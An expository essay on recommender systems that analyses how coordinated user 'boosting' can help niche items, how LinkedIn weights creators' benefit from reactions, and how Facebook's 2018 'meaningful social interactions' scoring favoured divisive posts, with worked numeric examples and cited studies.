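Suppose some majority users rate one niche item η, although their true rating is zero. Theorem 3.2 covers this case for what Fedorova and colleagues call a "picky" item, one whose fans like nothing else and which nobody else likes. These fans are the easiest for a recommender to miss. If the false ratings make the item's pattern large enough, the recommender keeps the pattern and the fans get the item they like. The majority users still get their favourites. Minority users who like other niche items still get something they rate zero, so they are no worse off.

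Two conditions are sufficient for this. The first is an upper limit on the false rating:

0 < η < κ

where κ is the lowest rating that any majority user gives to their own favourite item. If participants exaggerate beyond this limit, the recommender may conclude that they prefer the niche item and show it to them. The second condition makes sure that the recommender notices:

τ < √(min{σ², η²q + S} − η√p · A)

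Here q is the number of participants, S is the sum of the squared true ratings of the niche item, σ is the size of the smallest majority pattern, and p is the number of popular items. A is the highest total rating from the participants for any one popular item. η²q + S is the sum of the squared reported ratings of the niche item, so it increases with more participants and higher false ratings. The subtraction accounts for overlap, because if all the participants love the same popular item, the recommender can treat some of their niche ratings as part of a pattern it has already learned.

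In the example, suppose that four of the ten majority users report 2 for the niche item. The sum of squared ratings is still 90 for the popular item and rises to 2 × 3² + 4 × 2² = 34 for the niche item. Multiplying each user's two ratings together and adding up the products gives 4 × 3 × 2 = 24. The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues of the matrix

[90  24]
[24  34]

which are 98.9 and 25.1. The smaller singular value is therefore 5.01, which is above the threshold, so the recommender keeps both patterns. The two niche fans get their favourite. The four participants also get theirs, because they reported 3 for the popular item and only 2 for the niche one. Welfare rises from 30 to 36.

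The paper's second condition doesn't certify this case, because its right-hand side is √(34 − 2 × 1 × 12) = √10 = 3.16, well below the threshold of 4.5. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and here it allows for much more overlap than there is. It can never certify a collective when there is only one popular item. Every participant must rate that item above η, so the subtraction always outweighs what the false ratings add.

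Participants boost the niche item more effectively when they have different favourites. Suppose there are four popular items with ten fans each, and one fan of each reports 2 for the niche item. There are still four participants, but A falls from 12 to 3. The right-hand side becomes √(34 − 2 × 2 × 3) = 4.69, which is enough to certify the boost, and the true singular value is 5.62. If the model holds in practice, organisers should recruit from many fan communities.

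Changing the false rating or the number of participants in the original example shows how the boost can fail.

| Participants | False rating | Smaller singular value | Welfare | Recorded engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 4.24 | 30 | 36 |
| 4 | 1 | 4.47 | 30 | 40 |
| 4 | 2 | 5.01 | 36 | 44 |
| 4 | 4 | 6.15 | 24 | 52 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.45 | 30 | 56 |

A false rating of 1 is slightly too low to have any effect. A false rating of 4 exceeds the upper limit, so the four participants get a niche item they don't care for and welfare falls below its starting level.

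The last row shows a more surprising result: the boost fails if all ten majority users join in. The data then contain ten people who appear to like both items, and the recommender can describe them with a single pattern. The two people who like only the niche item are a minor deviation from that pattern, which the recommender does not capture. With a false rating of 2, the boost works with one to seven participants but fails with eight or more.

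Fedorova and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable η whenever their conditions allow one, and they prove that it tolerates some error in its inputs. The inputs include the threshold and the size of the smallest majority pattern, which protest organisers would have to guess. The limit on η is lower when a feed shows several items at once. If the recommender shows each user k items, the false rating has to stay below the rating every majority user gives their k-th favourite. Someone who scrolls through a hundred videos a day could boost a creator only slightly without seeing more of that creator themselves.

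### Why the platform gains

The TikTok protesters objected to what the platform did, but Fedorova and colleagues show that a successful boost can benefit the platform. They consider two possible goals for a platform. If it wants accurate recommendations, its goal is the same as user welfare in the model, so it gains whenever users do. If it wants engagement, they measure its success by the sum of all reported ratings. Each participant adds η to that sum, so q participants raise it by ηq. In the example, engagement rises by 2 × 4 = 8, from 36 to 44. More engagement usually means more advertising space to sell.

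The second result holds whether or not the boost helps anyone. In the table, engagement rises in every row where people report false ratings, including the one where welfare falls to 24. A company that measured only engagement would rate that failed boost above the one that worked. Inferring welfare from engagement has this problem in general, but in this example we can calculate both.

The result depends on participants adding likes without taking any away. On 19 May 2020 the instructions were to like *only* certain creators. Suppose the four participants in the example report 2 for the niche item and also withhold their ratings of 3 from the popular one. Engagement falls from 36 to 32, and welfare falls to 24 because the recommender now estimates that the participants prefer the niche item. A single day of unusual behaviour would have much less effect on a long record of likes, but a protest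 of this kind is not clearly good for the platform or for participants' feeds.

The model also assumes that liking takes no effort, which sets c to zero in the earlier rule for liking. Fedorova and colleagues argue that users who care even slightly about minority users therefore have a reason to join an effective boost. But on a platform with a billion users, one person's like will hardly ever decide whether the recommender keeps a pattern, so the expected benefit b is tiny and even a small effort could outweigh it. Participants may instead join out of what Sen called commitment, or because they enjoy taking part, though neither motive follows from the model.

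Giving altruistic likes less weight would have a drawback in this model. A recommender that identified and ignored the four false ratings would have a more accurate record of the participants' tastes, but it would go back to giving the two niche fans something they don't want. Lowering the recommender's threshold would be better, because it would serve the niche fans without any false ratings, though it would require more exploration.

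### Ten young-adult authors on Goodreads

Real tastes are less neatly divided than the theorems require, so Fedorova and colleagues also ran a simulation with data from Goodreads, a site where readers add books to virtual shelves and rate them. They trained a small open language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, to recommend young-adult books. For each reader, the model received up to 25 recent interactions from before 2015 and a list of four books published in 2015. It had to pick the two that the reader had shelved; the other two were random.

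The researchers trained one version on the true records of 85,238 readers and three on altered records. To alter the records, they chose ten little-known target books, each by a different author. They then randomly selected 80% of the training readers who had shelved one of the 30 most popular books and none of the targets. For each of these readers, they replaced the less popular of the two shelved books with a target book. They also inserted a highly rated earlier book by one, three or seven of the target authors.

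The test measured whether each version would recommend a target book to readers who had shelved it, when the two alternatives were by authors among the 100 with the most interactions. Boosting with three authors' earlier books gave the same results as boosting with one author's.

| Target author | Test readers | No boost | Boost, 1 or 3 authors | Boost, 7 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K.A. Holt | 26 | 58% | 96% | 96% |
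| Allan Stratton | 21 | 10% | 100% | 90% |
| Julie Mayhew | 18 | 33% | 94% | 94% |
| Matthew Crow | 15 | 7% | 100% | 100% |
| Edwidge Danticat | 15 | 7% | 93% | 93% |
| S. Walden | 13 | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Addison Moore | 11 | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| Alan Gratz | 10 | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Anna Martin | 10 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Gabriella Lepore | 10 | 40% | 90% | 90% |

The groups of readers are small, so one person can change an author's figure by up to ten percentage points, but the overall effect is too large to be an accident of small groups. Across the ten rows, the version without a boost recommended the target in 47 of 149 cases (32%), while the version with the smallest boost did so in 145 (97%). Picking two of the four books at random would have included the target half the time, so the version trained on honest data did worse than chance for these readers. This happened because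 it favoured popular books, much as Theorem 3.1 would suggest.

The simulation does not show that the boosted versions learned who wants these books. In the altered data, a target book was a correct answer for a large group of readers who had never shelved one, so the versions may have learned to pick those ten titles whenever they appear. Fedorova and colleagues report recommendation rates only for readers who had shelved the target, so a version that recommended it to everyone would have scored just as well. Offering the target books to readers who had not shelved them would test this.

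The harm to other readers looks small or moderate depending on the measure. Across 21,310 test readers, the share who got at least one correct recommendation fell by no more than 0.2 percentage points, from 98.8%. This is a lenient test, since random picks would get at least one book right 83% of the time. The share with both books right fell from 66.9% to 64.8% with the smallest boost and to 64.0% with the largest. With the smallest boost, other readers got about 490 fewer correct recommendations in total, while the target authors' readers got 98 more. These two figures can't be subtracted from each other because the tests used different alternatives. Each version was also trained only once, so some of the fall may be chance. Still, the simulation doesn't support the idea that boosting leaves other readers no worse off, and Fedorova and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not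 apply to it.

*Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), a related simulation by Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, examined fans who reorder their playlists to promote a song. The reordering had only a marginal effect on the recommender's performance. The participants' own recommendations stayed as relevant as before, which offers some reassurance to people who worry that helping an artist will worsen their own feed.

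### Overlapping tastes, smaller groups and bots

The least realistic assumption in the main theorems is that the groups' tastes are completely separate. In an appendix, Fedorova and colleagues prove similar results for groups whose tastes overlap. Majority users are defined as those whose favourite item is popular. Minority users have a favourite that is not popular, but must also like at least one popular item to some extent. When users rate honestly, majority users again get a favourite and minority users get something popular, and a collective can again improve on this.

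These results require an enormous gap in popularity. With n items and ratings between 0 and 1, their assumptions imply that each popular item's total rating must be more than 2^(5/2) × n^(3/2) times that of any unpopular item. For a catalogue of 100 items, this is a factor of about 5,700. To succeed, a collective must lift the niche item above the remaining unpopular items by the same factor, so it would have to be very large. As in the simpler model, the conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so boosting may well work in more ordinary circumstances, though the evidence for that comes from the Goodreads simulation rather than the theorems.

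The simulation relied on 80% of popular-book readers taking part. Fedorova and colleagues expect that smaller shares would also work, because the improvement was so large, but they did not test any. In their survey, only 20 people in 100 had ever boosted anything, and those people were not all boosting the same ten books. In the worked example, a single participant is enough because the niche pattern starts just below the threshold, but a very large collective undermines its own goal. Running the Goodreads simulation with 1%, 5% and 20% taking part would be a good first step toward finding out whether the same thing happens with real recommenders.

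A less visible assumption is that the recommender works from a complete matrix of ratings. Majority users who don't take part have all reported a zero for the niche item, so the recommender has data showing that they don't want it. On a real platform, most of them have never seen the item and have reported nothing. Collaborative filtering would estimate their missing ratings partly from the participants' false ones, and would probably show the niche item to many people who have no interest in it. Some might turn out to like it, but it would no longer be safe to claim that nobody ends up worse off.

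People with worse motives can use the same tactic. The theorems don't depend on why participants report false ratings, and Fedorova and colleagues leave bots and coordinated negative reviews to future work. Their model suggests that users with niche tastes would be most exposed. Suppose that, in the original example, eleven fake accounts each give a junk video a 3. Its total of 33 beats the popular item's 30, so the recommender now treats it as the most popular item. The ten majority users are unaffected because the recommender has learned their preferences. But it has dropped the two niche fans' pattern and gives them whatever is most popular, which is now the junk video.

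A platform that tries to block such attacks may block protests too, because in both cases many accounts suddenly engage with something their earlier behaviour gave no sign they would like. Real accounts with long histories are some evidence of a protest, but a hostile group can also consist of real people. A clearer difference is whether people who took no part in the boosting wanted the item when they saw it. In the example, two of them already wanted the niche item, while nobody wanted the junk video. To use that difference, the platform would have to find out what those viewers thought of the item, which it can't learn from the boosters' likes.

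## LinkedIn's feed: counting what a like is worth to its recipient

The TikTok protesters wanted to help creators, but a ranking objective built only from viewers' predicted actions doesn't include what a creator gains. In 2018, LinkedIn's feed began to rank posts partly by how much the author would benefit from a reaction.

LinkedIn made the change because most reactions were going to people who already had plenty. In an engineering post quoted by Social Media Today, the company reported that likes, comments and reshares were growing by more than 50% a year. It feared that the top 1% of users would get all the growth, while most creators were getting less feedback than ever. Members who received at least ten likes were 17% more likely to post again the following week than those whose posts got no feedback. Packt's *Creator-Side Optimization* (2018) explains that the old model predicted more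 interest in posts that already had many likes, so viral posts crowded out posts by people the viewer knew. E-Commerce Times lists the new term among LinkedIn's ranking criteria as a question about the viewer: "Who would benefit from hearing from the member?"

### What one more reaction does

LinkedIn first set the creator term by a rule of thumb. Tu, Lo and colleagues (2019) describe in *Feedback Shaping* how LinkedIn replaced it with an estimate for each creator. They assume that creators who find value in the platform keep posting, so they use the chance that someone posts again as a proxy for the benefit that person gets from likes, comments and reshares.

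They first trained a model to predict whether a member will post at least once in the coming week. The model uses the feedback the member received over the past month, their profile and their recent activity. They then ran it twice for each member, once with the actual feedback and once with one more reaction. The difference is the member's feedback sensitivity:

δpᵢ = P(i posts | aᵢ + 1, Xᵢ) − P(i posts | aᵢ, Xᵢ)

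where aᵢ is the feedback member i received and Xᵢ is everything else the model takes into account. If one more like would raise the predicted chance of posting from 30% to 34%, the sensitivity is 0.04.

These estimates are noisy for people who rarely post, so Tu and colleagues smoothed them with a curve of this form:

Cᵢ = Kᵢ × e^(−dᵢnᵢ)

Here nᵢ is the number of reactions the author can expect, Kᵢ is the effect of a reaction on an author who expects none, and dᵢ is how quickly that effect shrinks as nᵢ grows. With Kᵢ = 0.05 and dᵢ = 0.1 (both invented), one more reaction raises the chance of posting by 5 percentage points for an author who expects none, by 1.8 points for one who expects ten, and by less than 0.1 points for one who expects forty.

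The limit of 1 on a probability explains only some of the flattening, because a standard logistic curve has that limit built in and still didn't fit LinkedIn's data. A likely reason for the rest is that the first few reactions show new authors that somebody is listening, and later ones add little to that. Members who visited about once a month were much more sensitive to feedback than daily or weekly visitors, probably because they received less of it.

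### How a newcomer's post overtakes a popular one

LinkedIn adds the creator term to the viewer's predicted engagement:

score = w × (value to the viewer) + (1 − w) × P(viewer reacts) × Cᵢ

The weight w balances the viewer's benefit against the author's. Tu and colleagues call this weight α, but here α already stands for a viewer's concern for an author. The formula multiplies Cᵢ by the probability of a reaction because the author gains only if the viewer reacts. The example below uses invented numbers, with w = 0.2 and the curve above.

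| | Newcomer | Popular author |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted value to the viewer | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Chance that the viewer reacts | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Reactions the author can expect | 1 | 40 |
| Cᵢ | 0.0452 | 0.0009 |
| Viewer's part of the score | 0.0400 | 0.0440 |
| Author's part of the score | 0.0054 | 0.0001 |
| Score | 0.0454 | 0.0441 |

The popular post would rank first on the viewer's part of the score alone, but the newcomer's post ranks first overall. Once the newcomer can expect four reactions, their post's score falls to 0.0440 and the popular post ranks first.

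Even with a weight of 0.2, the author's part supplies only 12% of the newcomer's score, because changes in the chance of posting are small numbers. Tu and colleagues chose the weight by using simulations and then live tests to find values that did not noticeably reduce viewers' engagement. They note that such a sum also solves the problem of maximising value to viewers while guaranteeing creators a certain minimum. The weight therefore reflects how much LinkedIn could do for authors with little loss of engagement, rather than a judgement about how much an author's welfare matters compared with a viewer's.

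### LinkedIn's tests

An ordinary experiment would give the new ranking to a random half of viewers, but most people who post would then have viewers in both halves. *Using Ego-Clusters to Measure Network Effects at LinkedIn* (Saint-Jacques, Varshney and colleagues, 2019) describes a way around this. LinkedIn picks about 200,000 members, called egos, and randomly decides for each one whether their connections get the new ranking or the old one. It then compares the two groups of egos. The method requires changing the feeds of about 10 million people, and it tends to understate effects because some of an ego's connections end up in other clusters. LinkedIn was still refining the method years later (Su and Duan, 2023, *Improving Ego-Cluster for Network Effect Measurement*).

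Tu and colleagues used ego clusters to compare the rule of thumb with a feed that had no creator term, and then to compare the new model with the rule of thumb.

| Outcome for egos | Rule of thumb added | Model replaces rule of thumb |
|---|---|---|
| Creators who return, weekly | +5.26% (p = 0.02) | +3.5% (p = 0.19) |
| Likes, comments and shares on mobile | +4.99% (p = 0.01) | no clear change |
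| Likes, comments and shares on desktop | no clear change | +9.72% (p = 0.03) |
| Public contributors who get a response, daily | not reported | +4.9% (p = 0.03) |
| Reshares | no clear change | +12.04% (p = 0.04) |

The rule of thumb seems to have brought creators back. The evidence that the model improved on that rule is weaker. The extra rise in returning creators could easily be chance, and a few p-values of 0.03 or 0.04 are not very surprising among so many outcomes. Saint-Jacques and colleagues report a separate test that moved attention from popular posters to little-noticed ones. Egos became 0.3% more likely to contribute new content and 1% more likely to like existing content (p = 0.09 for both). These are net effects, because the egos included popular people who lost attention.

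LinkedIn had expected viewers to engage less and was pleased to find that they didn't. In the post that Social Media Today quotes, the company called the change "win-win" and said that members like seeing more from people they know. Tu and colleagues likewise found that 0.29% to 0.47% more people liked, commented or shared under the new model, depending on the weight.

These increases are weak evidence that viewers were better off. The new ranking shows people more posts by acquaintances who have had little response, which are the posts they are most likely to like out of kindness. In the rule for liking (v + αb + r > c), the author's benefit b is larger when a like is one of the first, so a viewer may like a post even if v is lower than before. In 2018, one of LinkedIn's measures was how often viewers gave a post its first like, which is a sensible measure of help to authors but a poor measure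 of viewers' interest.

Saint-Jacques and colleagues report an earlier LinkedIn experiment in which one mix of content raised likes, comments and reshares by 16%, while interactions with the feed fell by 12% and overall engagement by 5%. A company that looked only at likes and shares would have concluded that viewers preferred the new mix.

### Do reactions make people post?

LinkedIn's 17% figure compares people who may differ in many ways. Someone who has just started a business has more to post about and also gets more congratulations, so they might post again even if nobody reacted.

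Eckles, Kizilcec and Bakshy (2016) dealt with this problem in an experiment on 48.9 million Facebook users over three weeks in 2012, reported in *Estimating peer effects in networks with peer encouragement designs*. They randomly varied how each person's posts appeared to friends. Some people's friends saw an open comment box or the existing comments, while other people's friends had to click to see them. These changes raised the feedback people received by 0.2% to 1.3%. Because posters did not see the altered display, the researchers could attribute differences in posters' later behaviour to the extra feedback.

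They estimated that 10% more feedback causes people to write 0.7% more posts and to give others 1.1% more likes and 1.1% more comments. So feedback does make people post more, but not much more. When they ignored the random assignment and compared people who received more feedback with those who received less, these estimates were four to six times as large.

LinkedIn's model learned from that kind of comparison, and Tu and colleagues acknowledge that unobserved causes may influence who posts. If the model overestimated everyone's sensitivity by the same factor, the error would hardly matter, because LinkedIn could correct for it with the weight w. But if the error is larger for some groups than others, the feed will promote the wrong authors. The ego-cluster tests can show that the ranking works on average, but not that it helps the people whom feedback affects most.

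*How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) studies these differences with an experiment on 4.9 million Twitter users in September 2021. For two weeks, Twitter multiplied the ranking scores of a random third of these users by 16. The boosted users received an average of 724 likes, retweets and replies, compared with 269 for the others, but the median was 8 in both groups, so a small number of accounts got most of the extra engagement. Over the next two weeks, boosted users spent about 1% more time on Twitter and wrote an average of 0.66 more tweets, compared with a baseline of about 38.

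The researchers then estimated the effect of one extra engagement on each kind of user. On average, it led to 8.4 more seconds on Twitter, 0.042 more tweets and 0.1 more engagements given to others. With a simpler statistical method, they estimated less than one second of added time, so the average depends heavily on the method. Most users barely responded, while the most responsive 1% spent an average of 2.4 more minutes. These users tended to have older accounts and to visit less regularly.

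Mummalaneni and colleagues propose a score much like LinkedIn's, which multiplies the predicted chance that a viewer engages by 1 + λθ, where θ is the author's estimated response and λ is the weight on authors. They calculate that giving one extra engagement to each of the 48,716 most responsive users would add 114,894 minutes on the platform, compared with 6,102 from giving one to each of the least active 1%. So a company that wants more minutes might not help the people who get the least attention. These totals don't account for the authors who would lose attention to those selected.

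### Counting the same benefit twice

A LinkedIn spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that members who want to amplify someone's message, such as that they are open to work, should react to the post or reshare it. A like that follows this advice is better evidence that the author benefits, through encouragement and a wider audience, than that the viewer is interested in posts by job seekers.

LinkedIn's formula can count such a like for both the viewer and the creator. Tu and colleagues note that the viewer's predicted value already includes the chance of a reaction, and the creator term then adds it again. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer model that also predicts likes, comments and shares, and whether the viewer will spend a long time on the post.

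Counting the same like twice can be valid because one event can benefit two people, but it is a mistake to record the author's gain as the viewer's. For example, the nearly indifferent viewer described earlier has v = 0.2, αb = 1.5 and c = 1, and their like is worth b = 3 to the author.

| Viewer's motive | Viewer's gain | Author's gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sympathy | 0.7 | 3 | 3.7 |
| Commitment | −0.8 | 3 | 2.2 |

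A platform that treats every like as a benefit to the liker would credit the viewer with 0.7 in both cases. That is 1.5 too high for the committed viewer. The extra 1.5 comes from the viewer's reason for helping the author, and the author's 3 already includes that help.

If the extra 1.5 comes from sympathy, it is a real benefit to a second person, who is happy for the author. Including it is reasonable when estimating how well off everyone is, but harder to defend when deciding whose post to show. Suppose two authors would each gain 1 from being seen, and one has twenty friends who each care about them with α = 0.1, while the other has none. Counting sympathy makes the first author's gain worth 3 and the second's worth 1, so the platform would favour people for having friends. LinkedIn introduced its creator term partly to help people with small networks, which is a good reason to leave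 sympathy out of that decision.

Double counting also does no harm if the creator term only guarantees authors a minimum amount of feedback, because the platform is then not claiming that the score measures anyone's welfare. But the platform would still overestimate the viewer's interest in a friend's post, and so misjudge how much the guarantee hurts viewers.

A platform could correct for this by discounting likes on the viewer's side and counting them in full on the author's. In the earlier example, where viewers had a 40% chance of liking a friend's post and a 15% chance of liking a hobby video, the discounted values were 0.10 and 0.12. With w = 0.2 and the same curve as before, a post by a friend who expects one reaction scores 0.034, and a video by a popular creator who expects forty scores 0.024. The friend's post ranks first because a like is worth more to the friend than to the creator.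 If the friend also expects forty reactions, the post's score drops to 0.020 and the video ranks first.

Kwai, a short-video app with more than 100 million users, weights engagement signals differently for creators and viewers. *Creator-Side Recommender System* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that looks for suitable viewers for each new video, whereas most recommenders look for suitable videos for each viewer. It gives likes and comments more weight than the ordinary recommender does, because creators can see them, and gives watch time less weight, because creators can't see it. The same reasoning suggests relying more on watch time to judge viewers' interest, because watching a video is a less obvious way to please a friend than liking it. Watch time is also an imperfect measure of welfare, but politeness is probably not its main fault.

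### Is an author who posts more better off?

Posting is a form of engagement, and it supplies the platform with free content. The creator term therefore relies on revealed preference, as the viewer's side does. Someone may post more because they enjoy the response, or because they fear that going quiet will hurt their career. Mummalaneni and colleagues interpret an author's increased activity as the "incremental utility" of engagement, but they measured only what people did on Twitter and acknowledge that they did not study why.

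Another weakness of feedback sensitivity is that it measures how much a reaction changes an author's behaviour, not how much the author values it. A retired teacher who treasures every comment but would post every Sunday regardless has a sensitivity of zero, while someone who can't stop checking for likes may have a very high one. A platform that promotes the most responsive authors may therefore be choosing those who benefit most or those it can most easily keep online.

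The best reply is that posting takes effort and nobody has to do it. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, a 2026 paper that models the exchange between creators and a platform, defines a creator's payoff as the value of the attention they receive minus the effort they put in:

payoff = u(X) − e

A creator takes part only if this is at least zero. If people post more after a random increase in feedback, as they did on Facebook, they presumably expect the attention to be worth the effort.

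This shows that posting is better for the author than not posting, but not that the author is better off than before. Suppose an author receives attention worth 5 for effort of 2, a payoff of 3. If the platform then changes its ranking so that the best available option is attention worth 6 for effort of 5, the author will still post and will work harder, but the payoff falls to 1. LinkedIn's change is less open to this criticism, because it gives little-noticed authors more attention for the same effort.

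Such authors may well benefit even if they never post again. Someone who posts that they are looking for work, gets thirty supportive reactions and is hired the next week has little reason to post about it again. In LinkedIn's data, that person would look like a creator the feedback failed to retain.

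## Facebook's 2018 change to "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour interactions between people, a larger change than LinkedIn's and one with a more ambitious justification. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said this would strengthen people's relationships and improve their well-being. Mosseri (2018) explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and place those higher.

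In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) use internal documents to describe a second motive for the change, concern about declining engagement. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and employees feared that users might eventually leave. Zuckerberg said publicly that he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook but make that time more valuable.

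### What the research on well-being found

Moira Burke, a data scientist at Facebook, and Robert Kraut, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, did much of the research behind this idea. In their 2016 study, *The Relationship between Facebook Use and Well-Being depends on Communication Type*, 1,910 Facebook users agreed to take part. According to Carnegie Mellon University, each completed a monthly survey for three months, and the researchers matched the answers to counts of that person's Facebook activity in the previous month. The surveys covered satisfaction with life, happiness, loneliness and depression.

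People's well-being tended to improve when close friends wrote to them personally. Collins, in *How Friends Make Us Happy on Facebook*, quotes the paper's finding that reading posts friends had written for a wide audience, or receiving one-click feedback such as likes, brought no such improvement.

Facebook's *Online or offline, connecting with close friends improves well-being* (2016) summarises a related paper by Kraut and Burke, which reviewed two studies fifteen years apart. Negative mood rose by about 1% among people who read more stories about acquaintances, and other measures of well-being did not change. Facebook called the effects "all pretty small" and explained that well-being is fairly stable from month to month.

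Some evidence also suggests that contact on Facebook helps relationships. Burke and Kraut (2014), in *Growing Closer on Facebook*, asked 3,649 users about their relationships with 26,134 friends. Communication on the site was associated with changes in how close users felt to these friends, even after the researchers accounted for contact in person, by phone and by email.

Burke and Kraut used repeated surveys to rule out the possibility that happier people simply use Facebook more. But they did not randomly assign anyone to receive more messages, so other events could explain part of the result. For example, someone who has just got engaged is likely to be happier that month and to receive many comments from close friends.

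Even if the effect is causal, it is a poor basis for ranking a feed. People benefited from receiving personal messages, but a feed determines what people read, and reading friends' posts didn't seem to help. If Facebook shows me a friend's post and I write her a kind comment, the research suggests that she benefits. This is closer to LinkedIn's argument about authors than to a claim about my own well-being.

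### Points for each interaction

Facebook called its new measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* reports the measure's point values from an internal note of December 2017. Frances Haugen, a former product manager, disclosed the note among other documents in 2021.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
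| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. "You people make me sick" was long enough to count as a significant comment, but "So sorry" was not. The published accounts give no value for shorter comments, and they differ on event replies. Hagey and Horwitz report 5 or 30 points for these, depending on the reply.

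Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. The multiplier was 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

MSI had two uses. Facebook added up the points for interactions that had taken place and used the total to judge whether a change to the feed had worked. It also ranked posts by the interactions it expected. In a simplified form, with the same notation as before, the expected points from showing item i to user u are

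MSI(u, i) = Σₐ pₐ × k × P(a | u, i)

where pₐ is the number of points for action a and k is the closeness multiplier. The ranking also included a prediction called "downstream MSI", which raised a post's position if people further along a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it.

Employees had little more than a month to choose the points. They surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who the other person was than about the type of interaction. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as an exchange between the sharer and the sharer's friends. The employees also predicted how many more posts people would write in response to extra likes or comments, using experiments in which some posts got slightly more of them.

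All of this evidence concerned the people giving and receiving feedback. Jenna Burrell, a researcher Metz interviewed, noted that the document did not mention asking users about the content of posts or comments. It's also hard to see why a reshare with five words of text should get 30 points when many authors valued reshares so little.

### How a quarrel outscores condolences

Suppose 1,000 people see each of two posts. In one, a woman writes that her dog has died, and her friends respond. In the other, a stranger insults a local politician, and a few viewers argue in the comments. Assume interactions between friends count in full (k = 1) and, generously, that each short condolence also gets 30 points.

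| | Dog post: number | Dog post: points | Political post: number | Political post: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes | 30 | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| "Love" reactions | 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| "Angry" reactions | 0 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| Long comments | 4 | 120 | 40 | 1,200 |
| Short comments | 6 | 180 | 0 | 0 |
| Reshares with text | 0 | 0 | 5 | 150 |
| Sum | | 380 | | 1,455 |
| After the closeness multiplier | | 380 | | 436.5 |

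The political post scores higher even though its total is multiplied by 0.3. Eight people replying to each other five times each could have written all 40 of its long comments. The same argument among the author's friends would have scored 1,455, nearly four times as much as the condolences.

Facebook would count these totals after people had seen the posts. An accurate model would predict about 0.44 points per viewer, on average, for the political post and 0.38 for the dog post, so it would rank the political post first.

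Before launch, one employee asked whether giving reactions five times the weight of likes would fill the feed with controversial posts, since a post about buying a coffee would get a few likes while a political fight would get angry-face reactions. Colleagues answered that this was possible and that they were working to avoid promoting posts that bait people into responding.

### Publishers and parties change what they post

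In autumn 2018, Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". People shared it 13,000 times and left 16,000 comments, many of which criticised BuzzFeed or were part of arguments about race. Articles on self-care and animals did much worse, and he wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform."

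BuzzFeed had a financial interest in the matter, because its traffic had fallen by 13% in the first half of the year. But that November, a Facebook researcher checked the claim and found that links with more negative comments got more clicks, both for BuzzFeed and for 13 other publishers. The researcher warned that some publishers would exploit this in ways that harmed their audience.

Political parties told Facebook that the change favored negative posts. According to an internal Facebook report from April 2019, one Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from 50% negative to 80%. Stars and Stripes (2021) reports that Polish parties described a "social civil war" online. Spanish parties said that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

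These explanations come from the parties themselves, and a party that has become more hostile has a reason to blame the algorithm. Other evidence is suggestive but weak. Hagey and Horwitz cite a firm's estimate that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months, but that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, which could explain much of the rise. Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say* describes a study of local party pages in the United States, which found that engagement with Republican pages had risen significantly by autumn 2018 on Facebook but not on Twitter. The researchers could not establish that the new ranking caused the increase.

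Talaga, Batorski and Wojcieszak (2025), in *Negative news posts are less prevalent and generate lower user engagement*, examined about 6.1 million Facebook posts by 97 media organisations in six countries from January 2020 to April 2024. Negative posts were less common than others and got less engagement. Facebook was already revising the formula by then, and news organisations may behave differently from political parties, but the result counts against the idea that outrage is the best strategy for everyone who posts on Facebook.

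### The anger reaction and the reshare chain

Facebook changed the weights several times. An "angry" reaction was worth five likes at launch, and an internal report in December 2019 put it at four. According to the report, Zuckerberg had once suggested using the angry face to express dislike, but the ranking treated it as a strong signal to show more similar posts. In early 2020, Facebook reduced the weight of all the reaction emojis. It kept the weights equal because employees were wary of judging the value of different emotions.

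Facebook's own studies provided more evidence against equal weights. Nieman Lab had reported that "angry" was the most common reaction to political posts, and Facebook's researchers found that "angry", "haha" and "wow" were more frequent on misinformation and toxic posts than on other civic and health posts. The more "haha" reactions a civic post had, the less likely its viewers were to consider it trustworthy, important or good for their community. In Myanmar, people saw "haha" on a serious post as an insult.

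By September 2020, the angry reaction was down to 1.5 points, and Facebook announced that it would cut the value to zero. "Haha" and "wow" would get 1 point, while "love" and the new "care" reaction would get 2. Facebook would also stop counting deleted comments and single-character comments.

In the example above, this reform does not change the ranking if the points for comments and reshares stay at their launch values. The political post loses 100 × 0.3 = 30 points for its angry reactions. The dog post also loses 30, because its ten "love" reactions are now worth 20 points instead of 50. Most of the political post's score came from long comments, all of which Facebook would still count.

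The downstream prediction was a more promising target because Facebook's researchers had found that misinformation and violent content were especially common among reshares. In spring 2020, Facebook reduced the prediction's role in ranking civic and health posts, after early tests showed that this helped limit false content. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, proposed doing the same for other posts. According to her notes, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

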